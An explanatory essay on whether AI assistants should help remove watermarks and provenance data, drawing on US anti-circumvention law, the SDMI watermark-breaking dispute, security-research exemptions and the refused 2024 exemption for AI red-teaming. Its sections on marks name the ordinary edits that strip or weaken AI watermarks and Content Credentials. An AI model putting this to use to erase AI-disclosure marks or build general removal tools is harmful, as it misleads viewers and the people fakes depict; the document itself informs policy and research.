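# Should AI models refuse to help remove watermarks and provenance data?

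## Provenance marks, the requests to remove them, and the law against circumvention

A provenance mark is a sign attached to or hidden in a piece of content that shows where it came from, who owns it or whether AI made it. Examples include a photographer's name across a sample picture and a pattern in a generated image's pixels that software can detect but people can't see. AI developers have recently added many marks of their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began attaching signed records of origin to its generated images in 2024. It added a hidden watermark to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and in October announced an extension to text in the European Union, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic now watermarks the text its Claude models write.

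The same companies run assistants that edit pictures, write code and rephrase prose, and users ask those assistants to remove marks. One user wants to pass off a stolen photograph. Another wants to remove the time and place from a family picture before posting it. An AI model that treats both requests the same way either helps a thief or wrongs the second user. US copyright law has faced a similar problem since 1998, when Congress banned circumventing the digital locks on copyrighted works and then had to decide how to treat people with good reasons for doing it.

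### Four kinds of mark, and how they get lost

A visible watermark is a logo or line of text laid over an image or video. It records little, often just a name or the fact that AI was involved, but anybody can read it without software. Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* notes that large software companies are shifting towards adding visible labels, because consumers recognise them more easily than embedded data. However, someone who crops a picture to fit a page may cut the logo off without thinking about it.

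An invisible watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound of a file. OpenAI uses SynthID, which comes from Google DeepMind. It carries less information than a written record would, since a match shows only that an OpenAI tool generated or exported the file, not who made it or why. Reading it requires a detector, which OpenAI offers to the public on a web page. Because the signal is part of the picture, it often survives a screenshot, but OpenAI lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the ordinary things that can degrade it. An audio clip can also be too short for the detector to work with.

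A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, and whoever holds the key can test for it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the pattern survives copying and pasting, and may survive some editing. Heavy editing, paraphrase, translation or mixing with other writing can destroy it, and a very short passage never contains enough of it to detect. Far fewer people can detect this mark than the others. Anthropic makes its detector available to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and a few similar groups, along with some business customers that must check their own output.

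Content Credentials are digitally signed metadata stored in the file alongside the picture. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and hold more information than any watermark: which tool created the file, when, what edits followed, and who signed the record. Free checkers can read them. The signature lets a reader confirm that nobody has tampered with the record, but it doesn't keep the record attached to the picture. Uploading, resizing, re-saving in another format or taking a screenshot can each remove the record, and most people who do these things don't know it existed. Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, points out that text loses its metadata even more easily, since pasting it from an application into an email removes all the file-level metadata. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Edwards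 (2026) observes that every text editor strips metadata. Edwards deliberately strips it from each Word document before posting it online.

So a missing mark is weak evidence of anything. OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds no signal. The more awkward consequence for an assistant is that it routinely performs the operations that remove marks by accident (resizing, converting, paraphrasing, translating) for people who have never heard of C2PA.

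### What the marks are for

The technology of a mark doesn't settle who gets hurt when it disappears. That depends on the job the mark was doing.

Some marks claim ownership. A picture agency puts its name across a preview so that customers will pay for a clean copy, and a photographer adds a name and licence terms to the metadata, sometimes with a request that nobody train AI on the picture. Invisible marks can also serve owners. When advance copies of films leaked onto the internet in the early 2000s, the studios used watermarks to trace the source, as Grossman recounts in a law-journal article. Removing an ownership mark hurts the owner, who loses a fee, a credit or a way to trace copies.

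Other marks disclose that AI made or altered something. The person asking to remove such a mark may well own the picture, and the developer that added it loses little if it is removed. The harm falls on viewers who mistake an invented scene for a photograph, or on the person a fake depicts. These people are not part of the conversation, and nobody can ask their permission.

Still other marks are used to show that a photograph is authentic, and camera makers and news organisations are adopting the C2PA standard for this purpose. Removing such a record makes a true picture harder to defend, which hurts the photographer, the newsroom and anyone who later needs the picture as evidence, though it does not make a false picture look true.

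The term "Content Credentials" covers both data that discloses AI use, as in a file from an image generator, and data meant to show that AI wasn't used, as in a file from a news camera. A rule for models that mentioned only "Content Credentials" or "watermarks" would treat these opposite cases alike.

People also infer more from a mark than it shows. OpenAI warns that a detected signal does not show that content is accurate, unedited or legally owned. Anthropic notes that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so text can carry Claude's mark even though the ideas and most of the data came from elsewhere. A novelist who wants to remove the mark from a chapter that Claude proofread may be hiding something, or may be trying to avoid a false impression. Some marks are also forged. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024) described how propagandists could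 put AI marks on pictures of real events so that the public would dismiss the pictures.

### What a user can ask an assistant to do

Requests differ as much in the help they call for as in the mark they concern. If a student asks how an invisible watermark works, the assistant can explain without altering any file, and much of the answer is already on the developers' own help pages. When another user uploads a picture and asks the assistant to remove the logo, the assistant performs the removal itself, but on only one file, and it can see what it is removing.

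A programmer asks for a script that shrinks photographs for a website. The script may remove metadata as a side effect, or on purpose because metadata can reveal where somebody lives. Either way, the assistant will never see the files.

Any thorough paraphrase or translation can weaken a text watermark, whether or not the user knows the watermark is there, so an assistant could avoid this entirely only by refusing to edit prose. The user's stated aim is almost the only thing that distinguishes ordinary editing from watermark removal. If the assistant's own model watermarks its output, the rewritten text will carry a new watermark, which makes the problem somewhat less serious.

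Finally, a developer may ask for help building a removal tool for others to use. This form of help reaches furthest, and strangers will run the tool on files and for purposes that neither the developer nor the assistant can foresee. In their Council on Foreign Relations piece, Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta argued that watermarks are worth having because they create friction for the average user, even though they barely deter a sophisticated adversary. A convenient removal tool takes that friction away.

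### How section 1201 works

Copyright law also distinguishes between doing a prohibited act and supplying the means to do it, and it is stricter about supplying the means. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 implemented a treaty that the World Intellectual Property Organization adopted in 1996. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, believes section 1201 of the Act went further than the treaty required.

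The section deals with two sorts of digital lock. An access control stands between a person and the work, like the encryption on a Blu-ray disc or the password on a music service. The statutory definition, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* reproduces with the rest of the chapter, covers a measure that ordinarily "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can get at the work. A copy control lets people see or hear the work but restrains copying or some other use that the law reserves to the owner. One lock can be both. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026) sets out what the law prohibits for each:

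| | Getting past the lock | Supplying tools to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Copy control | Not prohibited, though the copying may infringe copyright | Prohibited |

The empty-looking cell reflects a deliberate choice by Congress. Copyright law already covered infringing copies, and Congress wanted to leave room for fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism and teaching.

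Both tool bans prohibit making, importing, offering or providing a technology, product or service that (a) is designed or produced primarily for circumvention, (b) has only limited commercial purpose or use apart from circumvention, or (c) is knowingly marketed by its supplier for circumvention. The customer's purpose does not matter. In 2004, a federal court in California held that customers' lawful uses were no defence for 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs. A general-purpose AI assistant would presumably meet none of the three criteria, because it has many other uses. But the bans also cover any "part" of a product, so a feature that a developer built and advertised for breaking locks could violate them on its own.

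Congress wrote several exceptions into the section itself, with detailed conditions. A nonprofit library may open a locked work only to decide whether to buy it. An encryption researcher must have obtained the copy lawfully, must need to break the lock for the research, and must first have made a good-faith effort to get permission. Other exceptions cover government investigations, reverse engineering so that programs can work together, the protection of minors, security testing, and the disabling of locks that secretly collect personal data about a user's online activities. Several exceptions, including those for libraries and privacy, permit breaking a lock but do not permit making or supplying tools to do it. The exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing allow some toolmaking, each within its own limits.

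The law has a procedure for needs that Congress did not foresee. Every three years, people petition the Copyright Office for exemptions. The head of the office, the Register of Copyrights, consults a Commerce Department agency and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress. The Librarian can then exempt users of a particular class of works for three years if the ban is hampering lawful uses or is likely to. The classes are narrow, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists film excerpts for documentaries separately from those for noncommercial videos, nonfiction e-books and massive open online courses. In the last completed round, which ended in October 2024, an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems was refused, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

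In the round now under way, the Office received 43 petitions for renewal, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. That exemption drew serious opposition, so its supporters must make the case for it again. The first comments on ten proposed classes are due on 7 December 2026, and renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

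The Librarian's exemptions don't apply to the bans on tools, which only Congress can relax. A person can therefore have an exemption to open a lock when nobody may lawfully supply a tool for doing so.

Section 1202 protects copyright management information, which is data that accompanies a work, such as its title, the names of its author and owner, and its terms of use. It prohibits removing this information without authority only if the person knows, or in a civil case has reason to know, that the removal will cause, facilitate or conceal an infringement.

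Anyone injured under either section can sue. A plaintiff may claim actual losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages: $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device or performance of a service under section 1201, and $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of section 1202. A court may triple the award for a repeat violation within three years, or cancel it if the violator had no reason to know the act was illegal. Violations are crimes only if they are wilful and committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty for a first offence is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison, and both double for later offences. Public broadcasters and nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions face no criminal liability.

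### Which marks are locks

Most provenance marks aren't locks at all. An access control has to stand in somebody's way, and a mark generally stands in nobody's.

A federal judge in Massachusetts restated the test for an access control in August 2026, in a suit by record companies against Suno, an AI music generator. The companies alleged that Suno had got past a "rolling cipher" on YouTube to download songs for training. Suno replied that the cipher controls copying, not access, because anyone can play the songs free, and that getting past a copy control is not a violation. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, let the claim proceed without deciding who was right about the technology. The judge wrote that a measure can be an access control even if it lets authorised users through, but not if people can readily reach the work by another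 route. He quoted an older appeals decision, which said that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door has no lock.

Most provenance marks do not restrict access to the work that carries them, so they are plainly not access controls under section 1201(a). Content Credentials use cryptography to sign a record, not to encrypt the picture, which opens whether the record is present, broken or missing. Watermarked text is still fully readable, and an image with an invisible watermark can still be viewed.

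A visible watermark on an agency's preview is a slightly harder case because it withholds the clean picture. But the agency's paywall controls access to the clean file, and painting out the logo does not bypass the paywall. The agency could argue instead that the logo is a copy control, since it spoils every copy. If a court agreed, making a tool designed to remove the logo would violate section 1201, but removing the logo would not.

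The nearest decided dispute concerned fonts, and the court rejected that kind of argument. A font file contains "embedding bits", a setting that indicates whether software may embed the font in a document. A student who made free fonts found that all of them were set to disallow embedding, and in 1997 wrote a small program to change the setting on all of them at once. In January 2002 the type company Agfa Monotype threatened the student with DMCA liability, according to Devroye, in *Type Design Information Page*. The company argued, in a statement archived by the Politech mailing list, that embedding bits were "obviously" a technological measure and that a legitimate purpose would not save the program. Agfa and another company made similar claims against Adobe over its Acrobat software and lost. Leinenweber (2005), in *Agfa Monotype Corp. v. Adobe Systems, Inc*, ruled that the bits were not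 encrypted or scrambled, that software needed no password to reach them, and that they did not prevent copying, since a program could copy the font whatever the setting. This is one trial court's decision, but metadata that records an owner's wishes seems very similar to an embedding bit.

A watermark can become part of a digital lock if devices are built to respond to it. The music industry tried this around 2000 with a watermark for songs that compliant players were supposed to detect and act on. A slide in USENIX's *So What's to Worry?* called it unclear whether that watermark was legally an access control or a copy control. Congress had already made one anti-copying signal for videotape binding by requiring new VHS recorders to respond to it. Section 1201 otherwise expressly leaves makers of computing products free not to design in a response to any particular measure. That presumably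 includes makers of AI assistants. Nothing in the section requires a model to look for a watermark or act on one, though newer laws on AI labels may.

Section 1201 is also a poor fit for marks that disclose AI, for two reasons. It protects only copyrighted works, and US copyright requires a human author, so it does not cover many wholly generated images, however their developers mark them. And only the copyright owner's permission counts under the section. The owner of a generated or AI-edited picture, if there is one, may be the user who wants the mark removed, while copyright law gives no say to the people the mark protects.

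## Research: the scientists threatened for breaking music watermarks

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record labels, electronics makers and software companies, was behind the song watermark that compliant players were supposed to check for. If people could remove the watermark without ruining the song, the players would have nothing to check. So in September 2000 SDMI published an open letter inviting anyone to attack the candidate technologies, with about three weeks to try and up to $10,000 for success.

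### The challenge, the paper and the letter

As Craver, McGregor and colleagues recount in *Reading Between the Lines*, SDMI challenged contestants to break four watermarks and two other security technologies, but gave them no documentation and no direct access to the software that embedded or detected the marks. For each watermark, it supplied a few sound samples. Contestants had to return one with the mark undetectable and the sound still good, and an SDMI server reported whether the attempt had succeeded.

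The paper's nine authors came mostly from Princeton and Rice universities. The best known was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist. They reported that SDMI's server had accepted their altered samples for all four watermarks. They couldn't properly test the other two technologies with what SDMI had supplied. Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings* described the team as one of only two groups that claimed to have beaten the watermarks.

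They also concluded more broadly that no publicly deployed watermark scheme would stop copying, because outsiders would work out how it operated. The experiment didn't test that claim, but it lends it some support. Outsiders with a handful of clips had needed less than a month, and a pirate with a shop-bought player would have had a working detector to study for as long as necessary.

Anyone who wanted the prize money had to sign over rights in the attack and keep the details confidential. According to a Slashdot summary from the time, Felten's team turned down the money and these conditions, and wrote up the results for the Fourth International Information Hiding Workshop, due to meet in Pittsburgh in April 2001. According to a declaration published by EFF (2001), the reviewers ranked the paper highly, and the organisers told the team in February that it had been accepted.

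On 9 April Felten received a letter on the letterhead of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body. Matthew Oppenheim, a senior vice president of the RIAA and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, had also sent it to Princeton officials, a conference organiser who worked for the US Navy and a Navy official. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) argued that the agreement contestants had clicked through to download the samples permitted attacks only within the challenge and gave them no right to publish what they learned. He also warned that disclosure "could subject you and your research team to actions" under the DMCA. The industry had a commercial worry as well, since music publishers had already licensed one of the watermarks, made by a company called Verance, as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported.

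The team withdrew, and on 26 April Felten (2001) read a statement to the workshop saying that the RIAA, the SDMI Foundation and Verance had threatened to sue the authors, the organisers and their employers. He said that litigation is expensive and uncertain whatever the merits, and that the authors had decided together not to expose everyone to it. Oppenheim then announced that SDMI did not intend to sue Felten or the co-authors and never had. eWeek's *Sound and Fury* compared that denial with the letter and found it hard to believe. The denial and the letter can both be literally true, since the letter used the word "could", but a university's lawyer reading it in April had no way of knowing that no lawsuit would follow.

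The method became public despite the withdrawal, because a copy of the paper had reached Cryptome, a website that publishes leaked documents, before the workshop met.

### A lawsuit that settled nothing

In June 2001 EFF sued on the team's behalf in a federal court in New Jersey. USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, was also a plaintiff. The plaintiffs wanted the court to rule in advance that the researchers could present their work. In Linux Today's *EFF, Edward Felten Launch Case Challenging the DMCA*, Felten complained that the industry's reading of the Act would make scientific progress on the subject illegal.

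The defendants replied that there was no dispute for the court to settle. RIAA and SDMI (2001) wrote to the judge on 21 June that the plaintiffs had sued despite repeated public statements that nobody planned to sue them. They opposed a fast timetable and said they would ask for dismissal.

Meanwhile, co-author Scott Craver presented the paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington in August 2001. IT World Canada reported that Felten called the event only a partial victory, because the organisations that had tried to suppress the paper would probably keep doing the same to others. In November the judge dismissed the suit, finding that there was no live dispute, and early in 2002 the plaintiffs decided not to appeal.

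So no court decided whether a scientific paper on a watermark's weaknesses can violate section 1201. The industry delayed the presentation by nearly four months with a letter it later disowned, and it never had to defend its reading of the law. The legal position remained about as unclear for the next researcher with a similar paper.

### Why the statutory exceptions did not protect them

The Act already had exceptions for encryption research, section 1201(g), and security testing, section 1201(j). Nobody tested either in court on these facts, so what follows is a reading of the text, which is fairly strict.

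| Condition | The SDMI team's position |
|---|---|
| **Encryption research** | |
| The work must study flaws in encryption, which the Act defines as scrambling and descrambling information with formulas or algorithms | A watermark scrambles nothing, and anyone could play the marked songs |
| The researcher must have lawfully obtained the encrypted copy | SDMI supplied the samples, but they were not encrypted |
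| Breaking the measure must be necessary for the research | Probably met |
| The researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission | SDMI had publicly invited attacks, then disputed how far the invitation went |
| The act must not infringe copyright or break other laws | Probably met, though the letter alleged a breach of contract |
| A court must consider the researcher's training, any notice to the copyright owner, and whether publication advanced knowledge or helped infringers | Training and peer review favoured the team, and the industry would have pointed to the details in the paper |
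| **Security testing** | |
| The tester must be accessing a computer, system or network | The team was analysing sound files |
| The owner or operator of that computer must authorise the test | Hard to apply to a song |
| The act must not infringe copyright or break other laws | Probably met |
| A court must consider whether the tester used the findings solely for the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer | Publishing to the world would count against the team |

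The first line of each list probably excludes the team, because Congress wrote about encrypted files and computer networks, and the SDMI marks were neither. A researcher studying the invisible watermark in a generated picture today would face the same wording.

The two exceptions also leave in place the ban on tools for defeating copy controls. If SDMI's watermark was a copy control, the team needed no exception to remove it from a sample, but no research exception covered their paper if it counted as a tool.

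Treating a paper as a tool was less of a stretch in 2001 than it sounds now. The year before, a federal judge in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, on its website. The Slashdot summary supposed that the RIAA would have brought the same kind of case against Felten's paper. Computer scientists often publish code with their findings, or describe a method precisely enough for a competent reader to write the code in an afternoon, and the Act contains no test for when a description becomes a technology.

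The permission condition is also a problem because it makes researchers seek approval from the company whose product may turn out to be defective. SDMI gave everyone permission in an open letter, but still objected once it saw what the researchers meant to publish.

### How much research the law has stopped

Nobody has a good count of abandoned projects, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one, since these projects don't produce papers. Some individual cases are well known. In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he had found serious flaws in HDCP, a system that encrypts video on its way to a screen, but he refused to publish the details because he feared prosecution when he traveled to the United States. Another group published an analysis of the same system a few months later.

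The most harmful delay on record also involved Felten. In 2005 he and a Princeton graduate student, J. Alex Halderman, found that copy-protected music CDs from Sony BMG installed software that left buyers' computers open to attack. They spent about a month consulting lawyers while people kept putting the discs into their computers. During that month another researcher found the problem independently and published it. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted a narrow exemption for testing such CDs.

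Survey evidence is thinner than the debate suggests. In 2016, a working group brought together by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, surveyed security researchers. Sixty per cent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The figure covers all legal threats, including those under computer-crime law, and reflects what researchers said they might do rather than projects they dropped. It supports the view that legal fear changes how researchers behave, but how much of that is due to section 1201 is unknown.

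### Repairing the gap through exemptions

The first broad exemption for security research came in 2015. It let people bypass access controls on computer programs to look for flaws in good faith, but only on consumer devices (including voting machines), land vehicles and certain medical devices. The research had to take place in a "controlled environment" and break no other law. For most of these devices, the Librarian of Congress delayed the start of the exemption by a year.

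In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of devices and the word "controlled", but still required that the setting be designed to avoid harm. The rule about other laws stayed, and it caused trouble because computer-crime law is vague about what counts as unauthorised access. A researcher who misjudged that could lose protection under copyright law as well.

GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code, objected to this kind of drafting in *FUD chills* (2021). FUD stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt". One of its objections was to the word "solely". Developers run automated tools that look for security holes and ordinary bugs in the same pass, and GitHub didn't want them to have to wonder whether this was still solely security research. Later that year the Librarian replaced the rule about other laws with a warning that breaking another law can still bring liability under that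 law. Doing so no longer cancels the exemption. GitHub welcomed the change in *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021), although the exemption still includes the word "solely".

The Librarian renewed the exemption in 2024, and another renewal looks likely. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security-research law, counted four petitions for it and no opposition on file in early September. The petitions came from the cryptographers Blaze and Bellovin, a vehicle suppliers' association, the researcher Michael Specter and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity. The Register has since said that the plan is to renew the exemption.

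Even as widened, the exemption wouldn't cover Felten's team, because it applies to computer programs and SDMI handed out songs. A researcher could probably rely on it to open up a watermark detector running on their own machine, but not to study the marks themselves in music, pictures or prose. It also leaves the bans on tools in place. Fourteen years after the letter, the exemption covered the work of the people who were petitioning by then, on cars, pacemakers and voting machines.

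### The constitutional challenge: *Green v. Department of Justice*

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an inventor known as "bunnie", sued the government in 2016 to have the law struck down instead. Green wanted to publish a book explaining how to get past security systems in order to test them, and Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people save and edit encrypted high-definition video. With EFF's help, they argued that section 1201(a) violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

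They lost in stages, though Green nearly won at the first. The trial judge threw out the claims against the law as a whole in 2019 but let the two men argue that it was unconstitutional as applied to them. In a ruling on that argument, which FindLaw reproduces with the 2022 appeal, the judge thought Green's book was unlikely to fall under section 1201(a), because its design, use and marketing would be educational. Huang did worse, because the courts thought his device would make piracy easy and refused to protect it while the case went on.

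Only the challenge to the whole law remained, and EFF (2023) argued it on two grounds in its brief. First, it argued that the exemption process, held every three years, is a licensing system for speech, because anyone who needs to open a lock to make a documentary or report a flaw must first persuade the Librarian. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, a licensing body for speech has to decide promptly and allow quick review in court. EFF argued that the Librarian does neither. Second, EFF argued that the law is overbroad. A law that burdens a great deal of protected speech can be invalid as a whole even if some of its uses are proper. According to EFF, section 1201(a) obstructs a vast amount of lawful speech, and people rarely use it for its supposed purpose.

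The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) defended the law as a regulation of conduct. It argued that breaking a lock or selling tools to break one is not speech just because someone may want to speak afterwards, and that the Librarian's exemptions loosen a general ban without regard to what anyone wants to say.

In August 2024, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the government in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). It held that the law was not overbroad, because the law does not single out expressive conduct and has a wide range of proper applications against piracy, and the plaintiffs had not shown that its improper applications were substantial by comparison. The court also rejected the licensing argument because the exemption process is neutral toward content and viewpoint, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024).

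The decision leaves a researcher free to argue that the law is unconstitutional in a particular case. But the researcher has to make that argument in court, and Felten had said in Pittsburgh that the paper was withdrawn to stay out of court. The earlier treatment of Green and Huang may be the more helpful part of the litigation. They had the same lawyers and the same stated ideals, but they got different answers because Green was writing an explanation and Huang was building a product that strangers would use.

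### The 2024 request to test AI models

By 2023 the testers had turned to AI, often to find out whether a language model or image generator gives worse answers about some groups than others, or produces sexual or hateful material it is supposed to withhold. The security exemption covers "a security flaw or vulnerability", which in the usual sense does not include a biased answer. Supporters therefore asked for a new exemption, and the U.S. Copyright Office invited comments on it and that round's other proposals in *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2023).

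The supporters included HackerOne, a company that pays independent hackers to find flaws for its clients, and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group. Academics also joined them, including Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations piece on watermarks. They wanted protection for good-faith research into "trustworthiness", not just security or safety, according to a memorandum of their August 2024 meeting with officials (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, 2024). Senator Mark Warner also wrote in favour. Cohen's *HackerOne Applauds Senator Warner's Support for Legal Protection of AI Red Teaming* quotes him calling research into bias and other harmful outputs essential to public safety and equity.

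Opposition came from copyright owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024) lists speakers including representatives of the coalition Joint Creators and Copyright Owners and of the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. None of these groups is an AI developer. They had an interest in keeping exemptions narrow, since a broad exemption for one kind of software can set a pattern for others.

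The Register recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed, although NTIA had supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024). The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) identified the obstacle to the research as the companies' control of their platforms, which the Librarian has no power over. Most of the models the researchers wanted to test run on the developers' own computers. A developer that dislikes a line of testing can suspend the tester's account, and an exemption from section 1201 doesn't give anyone a right to an account. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a comment on the merits of the research and that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201".

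Some supporters of the rejected exemption were fairly pleased. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* pointed out that the Office's decision rested partly on its finding that common techniques for testing AI don't violate section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked for that confirmation. The finding is better than a three-year exemption in that nobody has to renew it, but it is only an agency's view, and a court could disagree.

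It is not clear whether supporters have made the request again. The U.S. Copyright Office names only one of the current round's ten classes in its overview, the one on repair. Supporters would have had to file a new petition, since only exemptions already in force qualify for the simpler renewal process.

Some of them have gone to the companies instead. In January 2026 HackerOne published a voluntary framework meant to give legal clarity to outside AI researchers, including those who study safety and unexpected behaviour (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). This at least addresses the obstacle the Office identified, since a developer can promise not to cut off or sue people who test its systems, but developers that don't want the testing can decline to sign.

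### Telling a tester from an attacker

SDMI's server could not have distinguished Felten's altered samples from a pirate's, because the work on the file is the same and only the use of the result differs. An assistant asked to probe a watermark has the same problem, except that it also has whatever the user chooses to tell it.

Congress tried to separate the two by setting conditions researchers could meet beforehand, mainly that they work on a covered subject and try to get permission. Within three years of the Act's passage, the range of covered subjects was too narrow. Requiring researchers to seek permission favours the mark's developer, who has the most to lose from a bad result. A policy of refusing to help with any test the developer hadn't approved would have the same bias, and would exclude much of the independent testing from which the public learns whether a mark is reliable.

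The security exemption relies more on things the researcher controls: whose device it is, whether the setting is safe, and how the findings get used. These are better questions, but an attacker can give a chatbot the same answers as a scientist and, unlike someone who lies to a court, usually risks no penalty. Programmes that check identity can narrow this gap, though they disadvantage researchers without an institution behind them. For everyone else, the assistant can judge what it is being asked to produce more reliably than why. Explaining how a published attack exposed a weakness is close to Green's book. A false story about research does more damage when the request is for a polished remover that works on any file, which is closer to Huang's device.

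The comparison with 2001 has limits. A refusal may delay the researcher, but it doesn't threaten a university or a conference. Felten's team could have ignored an unhelpful chatbot and done the analysis themselves. The recording industry's objection also had some basis, because a detailed paper on a watermark already in commercial use helps people who want to remove it, even if the paper is peer reviewed. The team replied in the Pittsburgh statement that people benefit from learning the truth about the products they are asked to buy. That seems right in the SDMI case, because outsiders with very little information had defeated the marks, and record companies were about to build a market on them.

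## Accessibility: locked e-books, blind readers and the ban on tools

The first criminal prosecution under section 1201 began in July 2001, less than three months after Felten read his statement in Pittsburgh. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, was accused of supplying a program that unlocked e-books. His employer, Elcomsoft of Moscow, was selling the program as a finished product, whereas Felten's team had wanted to publish an explanation. The program could help a pirate, but also a blind customer who had bought an e-book whose lock stopped the computer from reading it aloud.

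### The prosecution of Sklyarov and Elcomsoft

Elcomsoft announced the Advanced eBook Processor on 22 June 2001, Information Today reported. Adobe's e-book format let publishers stop buyers from printing a book, copying passages or having the computer read the text aloud. The program removed all of these restrictions, so buyers could make a backup, move the book to another device or listen to it. They could also send the unlocked file to many other people.

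Adobe complained to Elcomsoft and then to the FBI. *Affidavit for Complaint* (O'Connell, 2001), sworn by an FBI agent on 7 July, accused Sklyarov of violating the ban on tools for defeating copy controls. The FBI arrested him in Las Vegas on 16 July, after he gave a talk at the DefCon hacker convention about flaws in Adobe's e-book security. The charge didn't require anyone to have copied a book illegally.

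Adobe had supported the arrest but backed away after protests and calls for a boycott, according to eWeek. The prosecutors continued, and in August they obtained an indictment that added Elcomsoft as a defendant and conspiracy as a charge. In a press release that EFF archived, the Justice Department said the program's main purpose was to remove "any and all limitations" on the buyer of an e-book, including the limit on reading aloud. In December the prosecutors agreed to set aside the case against Sklyarov, who would testify at his employer's trial. The program was legal in Russia, according to an Associated Press story reposted on Hackstory.

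Elcomsoft's trial was in San Jose in December 2002. The company faced four charges over designing and marketing the software and one of conspiracy, according to a CNET report in the Politech archive. Its lawyer, Joseph Burton, told the jury that Elcomsoft had meant to give legitimate owners some flexibility in using their books. The prosecutor, Scott Frewing, called the program a burglar's tool. InternetNews' *Sklyarov Takes Stand as ElcomSoft Begins Defense* reported that Sklyarov testified he had known the program could serve "bad purposes" and had urged the company to post a disclaimer. He also said the $100 price was meant to discourage hackers.

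The jury acquitted the company on every charge, although the jurors thought that the program did break the law, according to Out-Law News. They acquitted because Judge Ronald Whyte had instructed them that offering a product that could violate copyrights wasn't enough to convict. *ElcomSoft verdict* (2002) reports that they also had to find that the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to break the law. The foreman, Dennis Strader, said afterwards that the jurors had found the DMCA confusing themselves, which made it easier to believe that executives in Moscow hadn't understood it. Elcomsoft had also sold only 25 copies and had withdrawn the program within five days of being told it might be illegal, though prosecution witnesses said the company's only response to Adobe's requests was a notice on its website.

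Fair use mattered to the jury too. The defence argued that the program let people make personal copies of books they owned, and the jurors asked the judge to clarify "fair use" soon after they began deliberating. In a news report that Reinhold (2002) reposted to a mailing list, Strader complained that under the e-book formats "you have no rights at all".

The verdict is a poor guide to whether such a program is lawful. Before the trial, Judge Whyte had refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the tool ban applied even where buyers would use the program lawfully. Only a criminal case requires proof of wilfulness, so a publisher suing for damages wouldn't have needed to show what Elcomsoft's managers understood. Newspapers around the world covered the trial, so the next seller would have found it hard to claim ignorance of the ban.

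### An exemption for reading aloud

In October 2003, ten months after the verdict, the Librarian of Congress first allowed people to unlock certain e-books so that a computer could read them aloud. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) and five library associations had asked for the exemption. Publishers were disabling the read-aloud function in e-book software and blocking screen readers, separate programs that turn on-screen text into speech or braille.

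According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2003), the exemption covered a book only if every e-book edition blocked both functions. A publisher could therefore keep a title out of the exemption by issuing a single edition that allowed either one. Marybeth Peters, the Register at the time, thought she had to define an exempt class by the works in it rather than by who used them. So the exemption did not mention blind people as its users, although it existed because of them.

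The exemption nearly lapsed at its first renewal. The AFB and its allies had examined five titles, and not very thoroughly. Peters concluded that they had met their burden "if only barely", and it helped that nobody had urged her to refuse, according to the U.S. Copyright Office (2006). She also recommended loosening the condition so that the exemption would apply if every edition blocked either read-aloud software or screen readers. Read-aloud software plays a text from start to finish, while a screen reader lets a blind person move around in it, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

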